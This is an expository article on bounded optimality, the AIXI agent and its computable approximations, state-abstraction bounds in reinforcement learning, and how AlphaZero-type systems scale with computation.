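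l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the average value that program l achieves when it runs on M in those environments. V includes the effects of delay, so a program that computes for too long scores badly.

Such a program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. By definition, no other program would do better on average on that machine in those environments. This guarantee does not cover individual decisions or other environments.

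Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee scalability. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with three decision rules: a quick one that takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. They prove that when the deadline is known, running only the best rule that finishes in time is bounded-optimal. With a 4-second deadline, that is the quick rule. The table shows what happens when the same programs run on faster machines with the same deadline.

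| Machine speed | Quick rule only | Slow rule only | All three in turn | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The quick rule is optimal on the original machine, but on a faster one it only finishes earlier and does no better. The slow rule is optimal on a machine twice as fast but achieves nothing on the original. The program that runs all three rules in turn ties with the quick rule at the original speed, so bounded optimality gives no reason to prefer it there. It improves on faster machines, but at double speed it does worse than the slow rule because it spends time on the two weaker rules.

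Uncertainty about the deadline can provide that reason. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. It could use 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. As arrival times became more variable, the sequence's performance barely changed and its advantage grew. An agent that doesn't know how fast its machine will be faces much the same problem, because a faster machine can do as much work by a fixed deadline as a slower one can by a later deadline. A designer who wants graceful decline should therefore make variation in computing power part of the problem the program has to solve.

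### Allowing a constant factor

Exact optimality is a very strict standard, and a slightly different machine may need a different program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version by analogy with the way computer scientists compare algorithms, which ignores constant factors in running time. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

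V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

V\* is the program's worst result across environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. Once the environments are complex enough, the program on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. The same k must work at every level of complexity, so the program can waste a fixed share of its computation but not a growing one. The definition sets no limit on k, and the guarantee means little in practice if k is very large.

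This version doesn't require an agent to improve with more computation either. In the example with the four-second deadline, the quick rule already matches every rival on the original machine, so it passes the test with k = 1 even though it would do no better on a machine a hundred times faster.

Russell and Subramanian come closer to scalability with a universal program, which must be asymptotically bounded-optimal for every deadline or penalty for delay. They build it with the doubling construction, which joins programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in sequence. For the three rules, the sequence is nothing, quick, quick, slow. If each program is exactly optimal for its deadline, the universal program needs a machine only four times as fast to match the best program for any particular deadline. The construction also works for systems with several components, as long as the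 designer knows how to divide any fixed amount of time among them.

In their simple model, speeding up the machine is equivalent to postponing the deadline. This gives the universal program a kind of scalability, because at four times any given speed it does at least as well as the best program designed for the original speed. It never stays with the quick rule permanently, although its performance may rise in steps rather than smoothly. To stop, it needs either a signal that announces the deadline or a level of quality, set by the designer, at which to stop.

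### Why the best program is hard to find

Finding a bounded-optimal program is difficult because there are so many candidates. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian narrowed the search to programs that run a fixed list of rules in order. Forty rules still allow about a trillion sequences, even counting only those ordered from worst to best. Their method builds the best sequence from shorter ones, which takes roughly 1.3 million steps if the rules' running times are 1 to 40 seconds. This works only because the method treats each rule as a fixed unit with a known running time and quality.

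A designer can also learn the rules from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the true value, the finished program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. This learning happens before the agent starts work. Russell and Subramanian leave open what bounded optimality means for an agent that keeps learning, and suggest that a program too small for its environment may have to keep rewriting itself.

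No comparable shortcut is known for richer kinds of programs. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, agrees that bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, but argues that proving an agent bounded-optimal will typically be impossible because the design problem is intractable. He adds that the definition depends on the problems the agent should expect, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. The designer of a general agent has no record to consult, unlike the designer of a mail sorter, who can measure how often letters arrive. AIXI and its time-limited version, AIXItl, avoid choosing a particular domain by giving more weight to simpler environments.

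## Can an ideal agent that needs unlimited computation be approximated?

AIXI allows for every environment that a computer program could simulate, but no machine can run it. Attempts to approximate it have either kept its guarantees but required an infeasible amount of computation, or become practical by giving up most of its generality.

### The formula

AIXI chooses an action at every step until a final step m. In this setting the agent acts first in each cycle, so at step t its history consists of the actions a₁…aₜ₋₁ and the percepts e₁…eₜ₋₁. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the next action as

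aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ,

where

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q simulates a possible environment by taking the agent's actions as input and printing percepts. The sum ξ includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, together with one possible future. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until step m. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. It picks the best action at each step but averages over percepts because it can't choose them.

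Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. If action A would earn 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, it scores 8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8. If action B would earn 0.5 and 10 respectively, it scores 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 10 = 14, so AIXI chooses B. If the next percept contradicts the longer program, AIXI drops that program from the sum, which is the only learning rule it needs.

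### How good is AIXI?

AIXI soon learns to predict its environment well. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts a proof of Hutter's to show that in any computable environment μ, AIXI's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693 however long the agent runs, so nearly all its later predictions must be very accurate.

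But accurate predictions do not guarantee high reward. In an example from Hutter, an agent must first choose between two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. Heaven is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in another, so whichever door the agent picks, it earns nothing in one of the two environments. No amount of computation helps, because the agent has no evidence about the doors until it has gone through one.

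What AIXI does achieve is the highest possible average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale that keeps the sum finite. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top. They expect it to rise smoothly with computation if the algorithms are ideal, although a real system's performance on particular tasks may rise unevenly. They also note that a specialized system may beat AIXI on any given set of tasks, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the set broadens towards everything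 computable.

AIXI has the highest score by definition, so the score can't serve as independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The score also depends on the choice of U. A universal computer that can run some complicated environment from a one-bit instruction gives that environment an enormous weight. Changing U alters program lengths by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore, but a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 10³⁰. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. They also showed that AIXI's optimality on average depends on the choice of U, and concluded that these results undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal.

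### Running every short program

To compute ξ exactly, a machine would have to determine which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. Hutter notes that if a machine runs more and more programs for longer and longer, its chosen action will eventually settle on AIXI's. But the machine can never determine whether its choice has settled, and the convergence is extremely slow. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because possible futures multiply with every step, just as possible histories do.

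Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, searches for good policies instead of models of the environment. It considers programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward, averaged over AIXI's mixture of environments. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. To avoid selecting programs that inflate their estimates, it admits only those with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the true value.

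To find these programs, AIXItl writes out every string of a fixed length l_P, keeps the strings that are valid proofs of this kind, and discards any program longer than l. It then runs all the remaining programs in every cycle. Any program that runs longer than t gets an estimate of zero. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, which may be a different program from one cycle to the next.

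The computation time per cycle is of order t × 2ˡ. For l = 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, this is roughly 10³⁰ × t. If each program needed a millionth of a second, a single action would take 40 million billion years. The search for proofs takes a further l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, to order of magnitude, or about 10³⁰⁷ for proofs of 1,000 bits.

Hutter proved that no program within the limits has a higher estimate than the one AIXItl follows. This doesn't guarantee the highest reward, because AIXItl may pass over a program that acts well but has no short proof of its worth in favor of a mediocre program with a better proof. Switching programs can also cause trouble, just as even a strong chess player may find it hard to take over someone else's game halfway through.

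AIXItl is a contract algorithm, because someone has to fix t, l and l_P before it starts. In any given situation, raising these limits never lowers the highest reward estimate, since every program that qualified before still qualifies. The reward AIXItl can guarantee therefore never falls, though its actual reward might. With t fixed, ten times more computation per cycle allows programs only about 3.3 bits longer. Hutter expects, but does not prove, that AIXItl's behaviour approaches AIXI's as all three limits grow.

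### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

For a narrower class of problems, Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by a factor like 2ˡ. A problem is well defined if a formal specification fixes the correct answer for every input x. An older method, Levin search, runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the time, and checks their outputs. If a 100-bit program solves the problem, Levin search may take 10³⁰ times as long as that program does. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm M whose running time satisfies

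time_M(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·T_p(x) + c_p

for every program p that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit t_p(x). T_p(x) is the time it takes to compute that limit, which is often short. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. On hard enough inputs, M is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program with an easily computed time limit, even if nobody knows what that program is.

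M runs three processes at once. The first uses 10% of the computation to go through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within some time limit. The second uses another 10% to compute those limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit so far, first for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes. This is the doubling method again, and it keeps M from spending too long on a slow program before finding a faster one.

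The exponential factor has moved into c_p, which is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits, times a further constant factor. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Even if a much faster method exists and has a proof this short, the search would be faster than the standard method only when n is at least about 10¹⁰³, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Hutter describes the bounds on the constants as "tremendous".

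M still gives answers in the meantime. If the specification is itself a program, M runs that program until the search finds something better. The repeated restarts and the two search processes make M up to 3.75 times slower than running the program directly. M is nearly optimal in the limit, but with any practical amount of computation it only runs the original program more slowly, and its extra computation brings no benefit.

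### An agent that runs on a workstation

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaces the mixture over all programs and the exact planning, the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run.

For prediction, it uses context-tree weighting, which guesses the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. A context tree specifies how many recent bits matter in each case. For example, one tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.3 whenever the last two bits were 1 and then 0. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has preceded b ones and a zeros, the estimated probability of another one is

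(b + ½) / (a + b + 1),

which is 0.7 after three ones and one zero.

The agent doesn't know the right tree in advance, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D and gives smaller trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, about 458,000 of depth at most 5, and 4 × 10²² of depth at most 7. Context-tree weighting computes the exact average without listing them. The only choice at each point in a tree is whether to stop there or look one bit further back, and a new bit affects only the points along its own context. The work per bit therefore grows in proportion to D and doesn't increase with the length of the history.

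For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the learned model instead of examining them all. Each simulation follows promising actions through the part of the tree it has already built, adds a new branch, continues with random actions up to the planning horizon, and updates the average reward of every action along the way. Within the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

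average reward + C √(log N / n),

where the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it has tried the action, and C sets how strongly it favours neglected actions. Suppose that C = 1 and that after 100 visits, one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another 0.4 over 10 tries. They score 0.83 and 1.08, so the simulation tries the second. This is an anytime algorithm, because the agent can act on its current averages whenever time runs out.

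Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. In Tiger, a pot of gold is behind one door and a tiger behind another. The reward is 10 for opening the door to the gold, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening, which correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the safer-looking door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two matching reports, it is +6.7, so the agent must plan to listen at least twice. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door. The other tasks were three mazes or grids, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

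The agent first explored each task to learn a model. Veness and colleagues then stopped the exploration and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 steps. On every task except Pac-Man, where the best possible score is unknown, the agent came close to optimal with the following resources.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
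| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Tasks that needed more experience did not always need more computation. Kuhn poker took 200 times as much experience as Tiger but a hundredth as many simulations. On most tasks, 1,000 simulations per action were enough for good performance, and the two Tiger tasks were the main exceptions. Performance also depended on how the agent used its simulations. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compared only first actions and chose the rest at random, the average reward in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97 with the same number of simulations. On the other seven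 tasks in the table, the difference was at most 0.05.

Pac-Man is much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible underlying states. The agent's reward rose both with more experience and with more simulations per action. This is the best evidence that the design scales, though it comes from one game. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each step takes 26 bits to record and the context depth was 96 bits, so the agent's predictions used only about four steps of history. It also planned only four steps ahead.

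More simulations can't overcome these limits. As their number grows, the search provably converges to the plan that the learned model rates best up to the horizon, but that plan may work poorly in the real environment if the model is wrong. Veness and colleagues say that the agent will do poorly wherever a context tree of limited depth predicts badly, and that it could not realistically cope with camera images or sound. They also had to make it explore by taking random actions, because working out the value of exploration, as AIXI does, would take too much computation. They argue that the agent should approach the best possible average reward in environments where no mistake is permanent and a fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict the next, though they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous".

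### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

A large language model predicts text far better than a context tree can, and some researchers see its training as another way to approximate AIXI. During pretraining, a network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a sequence. If it gave probability p to the piece that came next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. A 50% prediction gives a loss of one bit, while a 94% prediction gives a loss of about 0.09 bits if it is right and about 4 if it is wrong. The total loss over a file is roughly the file's size when compressed with these predictions, so better prediction means better compression.

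Suppose half the coins in a bag always land heads and the rest are fair. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it three times and gets three heads. The probability that the coin always lands heads is then 8/9, so the probability of a fourth head is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. A network trained on many such sequences gets the lowest average loss if it outputs exactly this probability after three heads. It doesn't have to list the kinds of coin or calculate their probabilities, because training has adjusted its weights to produce the answer directly.

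The same reasoning applies to richer sources, such as randomly generated programs. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on sequences from these programs would be a mixture over all programs, much like the one in AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and colleagues for the claim that such training could in principle reach the universal limit. Based on a separate 2026 paper led by Tim Genewein, they describe pretraining on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

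It is a mathematical fact that the correct mixture has the lowest expected loss. It does not follow that a real network gets close to it. The argument assumes that the network can represent a good enough predictor and that training can find it. Internet text also doesn't come from random programs, so even a perfect predictor of it would not be AIXI's predictor. (For building useful systems this may be an advantage, since people care more about the actual world than about the average computable one.)

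AIXI must plan as well as predict, but Genewein and colleagues report, citing Catt and colleagues (2023) and Kim and Lee (2026), that the predictor could in principle take over most of the planning. For instance, it might forecast the agent's own later actions as well as the percepts that follow. The agent would then need to compare only its possible next actions, instead of searching through every long plan. This would shift much of AIXI's planning computation from test time to training.

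Genewein and colleagues infer that a general agent could consist of a powerful pretrained predictor with explicit search and planning on top. MC-AIXI-CTW also separates prediction from planning. They leave open how far current AI agents fit this description, and whether further training with rewards already teaches language models to plan implicitly. They acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that current models are still weak at continual learning, very long contexts and reliable planning. They conclude that the case for taking today's methods to superintelligence is "neither complete nor conclusive".

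## Can compact descriptions of the world make a general agent scale?

No history repeats, so what an agent learns after one history never applies exactly again, however fast its processor is. To learn anything useful, the agent has to treat some different histories as alike.

Majeed therefore places an abstraction map between the agent and its environment. The map φ: H → S assigns every history to one of a finite number of states. The agent learns and plans with these states, which recur, unlike histories. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has gone through every kitchen cabinet since the morning. Its shopping list is a state. The list leaves out the order in which the robot opened the cabinets, but the robot doesn't need that order to shop.

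Majeed calls this framework abstraction reinforcement learning and uses it to pursue scalability. A machine with little memory or processing power can use a coarse map with few states, and a larger machine can use a finer one. The small kitchen computer might record only whether there is flour, while the large one records how many grams are left. This works only if merging histories doesn't ruin the agent's decisions, so most of the theory is about which histories an agent can safely merge.

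### What a Markov state has to predict

The traditional answer is to merge histories until the result is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, however the agent got there. For a map φ, this means that

P(s′, r′ | h, a) = p(s′, r′ | s, a) for every history h with φ(h) = s.

Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an MDP if the state is the position on the board. A single photograph of a flying ball is not a Markov state, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but two photographs in a row come close.

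MDPs are popular because good algorithms exist for them. The optimal value of an action satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [r′ + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The same equation holds for histories, but there the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left. In an MDP the states come round again, so an agent can solve the equation in a time that grows only polynomially with their number.

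A Markov state has to predict the next state in full, including details that have no effect on reward. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an agent that sees through a camera. If the agent gets a sharper camera, a Markov description needs more states to predict the sharper images, even if the agent could earn just as much reward with the old ones.

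### Merging histories that are worth the same

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, dropped the requirement that the merged process be Markovian. In his scheme, the map may merge two histories h and g if every action has nearly the same optimal value after both:

|Q\*(h, a) − Q\*(g, a)| ≤ δ for every action a.

Q\*(h, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on.

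One of his examples merges four observations into two states, a low one and a high one. The agent's actions make no difference in it, which keeps the arithmetic short. With a discount factor of 0.5, the low state is worth 2/3 and the high state 4/3. Two observations, A and B, belong to the low state. After A, the agent earns 1/6 and is equally likely to find itself in either state next. After B, it earns nothing but always moves to the high state. Their values are

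A: 1/6 + 0.5 × (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 4/3) = 2/3

B: 0 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3.

The merged process isn't Markovian, since the chance of staying in the low state is 50% after A and zero after B. But an agent can still plan as if it were. It builds a substitute MDP by averaging over the histories in each state. If A and B each account for half the visits to the low state, the average reward there is 1/12 and the chance of staying is 25%, so the substitute values the state at

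1/12 + 0.5 × (1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 4/3) = 2/3,

which is correct. Any other mixture of A and B gives the same answer, because A's higher immediate reward exactly offsets its worse prospects.

Hutter proved that if the agent finds the best policy for the substitute MDP and follows it in the real environment, it loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy, whatever weights it used for the averages.

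Merging histories that share a best action can still lead an agent to choose a worse one. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that cares only about its next reward is in one of two situations. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the first and 1 in the second, while action β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads back to the first situation, and β leads to either with equal probability. An agent that can't tell the situations apart therefore finds that α gives 1/6 on average and β gives 1/4, and it chooses β.

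### How many states are enough?

To build a map, Hutter divides the range of possible action values into narrow bins. Two histories share a state if the values of all their actions fall into the same bins. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). To keep the agent's loss below ε, the bins must be ε(1 − γ)²/2 wide, so each action needs 2/(ε(1 − γ)³) of them. With A actions, the number of states is at most

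(2 / (ε(1 − γ)³))ᴬ.

(Hutter's original bound has a 3 in place of the 2, which he and Majeed later tightened.)

Suppose γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible return. Each action then needs 20,000 bins, so an agent with four actions needs at most 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, states.

The formula has no term for the environment, so the limit is the same for a board game and a city, and a sharper camera doesn't raise it. This guarantee is valuable for a general agent because its designer can't know the environment in advance.

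The bound also formalizes graceful decline as memory shrinks. With four actions, halving the number of states raises the guaranteed limit on the agent's loss by only 19%. But adding memory also lowers the limit slowly. Doubling the number of states lowers it by 16%, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many states. The agent's actual loss may be below the limit with either more or less memory.

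The main weakness is that the limit on the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, A. A robot with ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible actions, and the limit on its number of states has 4,405 digits.

### Splitting one action into small choices

Majeed and Hutter reduced the exponent to 2 by having the agent make one binary choice at a time, so the robot sets its ten switches one after another. A layer of software between the robot and the environment stores the choices, returns a dummy observation and zero reward after each, and passes on the complete action after the tenth. If actions don't naturally divide into binary choices, any binary numbering of them works.

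In an ordinary MDP, this only moves the problem from the actions to the states, because the agent now has to remember its unfinished choices. With four actions, each state becomes three: one before the first choice and one for each outcome of that choice. But Hutter's bound holds for every environment, including the one the agent experiences through the extra layer, so these additional histories don't raise it.

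The price is a longer planning horizon. An action now takes d = log₂ A steps, so the discount factor per step has to be γ^(1/d) for the whole action to be discounted by γ. With γ = 0.9 and ten switches, it rises to about 0.99. Majeed and Hutter proved that a near-optimal policy for the binary version is also near-optimal in the original environment, and that the number of states is at most

4⌈1 − γ + log₂ A⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶),

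where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The number of actions now enters only through its logarithm.

In their 2021 paper, Majeed and Hutter lowered the bound again by recording less about each history. Hutter had hoped to merge histories that have the same best action and nearly the same optimal value, which would have made the number of states proportional to A, but Jan Leike found a counterexample. Merging introduces small errors, which can make a much worse action look best. The 2021 map therefore also records which actions are nearly optimal, so the agent still picks one of those if the substitute MDP is wrong about the best action. The paper proved that such maps are safe, which Majeed had only conjectured in his thesis earlier that year, after finding no counterexamples among randomly generated MDPs.

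The table gives the maximum number of states under each bound for γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1.

| What the map records | 4 actions | 1,024 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every action | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ |
| Value of every action, binary choices | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best value, best action, near-optimal actions | 1.2 million | 3.4 × 10³¹⁵ |
| Best value, best action, near-optimal actions, binary choices | 1.6 million | 180 million |

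In 2020, Majeed and Hutter warned that the bound would still be huge for any reasonable error and discount factor. The later result lowers it considerably. A table of 180 million states, with a value for each of two choices, takes about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits on a laptop. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% error, the limit is 16 billion states, which needs a large server. Extra memory also helps more, since ten times as many states now reduce the guaranteed loss to a tenth.

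An agent may run out of experience before it runs out of memory. If an environment needed all 180 million states, a robot that took one action per second would need more than a year just to try both actions once in each state.

### Learning when the map is given

If the agent is given a good map, it can learn the substitute MDP by counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state and reward. Hutter showed that these frequencies converge to the right averages under fairly weak conditions. The main condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

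The agent can also skip the model and learn the action values directly. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, stores one number q(s, a) for each state and action, and after every step adjusts it:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α(r′ + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)),

where α is the step size. If the stored value is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the stored value rises to 2.17.

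Researchers had proved that Q-learning finds the optimal values in MDPs and in some merged versions of finite MDPs. Majeed extended the proof to environments with infinitely many underlying situations, including some that change over time. He found that Q-learning converges if and only if all histories in a state have the same optimal action values. The condition is necessary because Q-learning stores only one value for each action in a state, and that value can't equal two different optimal values.

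This result may explain why Q-learning often works in problems that are not MDPs, but it requires the values to match exactly. The bounds in the table limit the number of states only if small differences in value are allowed. So no map is certain to have both guarantees, although an agent with an approximate map can still learn by counting.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that Q-learning can still converge when the condition fails, but to the solution of an equation with averaged rewards and transitions, which may differ from the true optimal values. The paper treats designing an agent as choosing which histories to merge, and recommends minimizing the resulting error. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives a convergence theorem for ergodic environments, in which long-run averages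 converge. It also describes earlier work in which an agent came close to optimal using only a fixed window of recent measurements, provided that older measurements gradually stopped mattering. Such a window is a map that a designer can write down without knowing any action values.

### Finding the map

Hutter's map, by contrast, groups histories by their optimal action values. Hutter himself raises the objection that an agent that knew those values could choose the best action without the map. He replies that an agent could search for a good map among a large collection of candidates, and that his theorems widen this search because the agent no longer has to reject maps whose states aren't Markovian.

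The agent can't judge a candidate map in isolation, however, because even a map that puts every history into a single state produces a substitute MDP with a consistent solution. Hutter suggests comparing maps of different fineness. If merging two states leaves the action values and the best policy unchanged, the agent keeps the coarser map; otherwise it returns to the finer one. With unlimited data and at least one exact map among the candidates, an exhaustive search of this kind finds an exact map with as few states as possible.

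Exhaustive search is infeasible, since there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to merge just 100 states into two. With limited data, the agent also can't be sure whether two values really differ. Algorithms from 2011 to 2013 could choose among maps with a guaranteed limit on the reward lost while learning, but they assumed that at least one candidate map gives an MDP. Hutter thought that most of their proofs would hold without this assumption, but he listed finding a learning algorithm with such guarantees for maps beyond MDPs as an open problem. Majeed's thesis offers several ideas toward such an algorithm, and the 2021 paper doesn't address how to learn maps.

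Even an agent given the right map would face a second difficulty. The bounds cover the number of states, but not the computation needed to work out which state a history belongs to. Suppose an agent receives a sequence of mathematical statements and earns a reward for saying correctly whether each is provable. Only two states matter, "provable" and "not provable", and the best policy for them is trivial. But the map must do all the theorem proving to sort the statements, so a small machine could store the two states and still be unable to run the map. For a compact description to make an agent scale with computation, the map itself must also run on a small budget and sort histories better on a larger one.

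## Which architectures improve with computation, and which stop?

A simple way to compare architectures is to ask how much each would improve with ten times as much computation. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying roughly 500 rules its developers wrote by hand. On a processor ten times as fast, it would give the same recommendation sooner. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), plays better with more computation for training or for choosing each move.

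### Search and learning that improve each other

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a tree search with a neural network that it trains by playing against itself. For each position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, a high average value and few visits so far. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π(a).

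Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result of the game. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) The first term pulls the estimate v towards real results, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. If the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but the search visits A 200 times and B 600 times because B keeps leading to better positions, the training target is 25% for A and 75% for B. After enough such updates, the network favours B before any search begins, so the next search can spend its simulations on what follows B. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this cycle improves play only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

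AlphaZero began with random play and the rules of the game. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialized chips. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the match doesn't compare them at equal computation. When Silver and colleagues gave both programs more thinking time, AlphaZero's rating rose more steeply than Stockfish's. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety, but it improved too. Handwritten knowledge therefore doesn't stop a program from scaling if a search can still change its move.

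Jones (2021) measured the returns in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, ten times more training computation raised an AlphaZero-type agent's Elo rating by about 500 points. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−500/400)) = 95%.

According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), this gain was the same on every board size, and other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Each further 500 points requires ten times as much computation as the last. The gains also depend on using larger networks, because any network of a fixed size eventually stops improving.

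Jones found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search at test time. An agent that uses 1,000 units of compute to train and 1.5 units per move would therefore play about as well as one that uses 10,000 to train and 0.1 per move. After about 6,400 moves, the second agent would have used less compute in total. Agents also played better when given more search than they had trained with. In one set of Jones's experiments, every agent trained with searches of 64 positions and then played with larger or smaller ones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of these results and accurately predicted the others.

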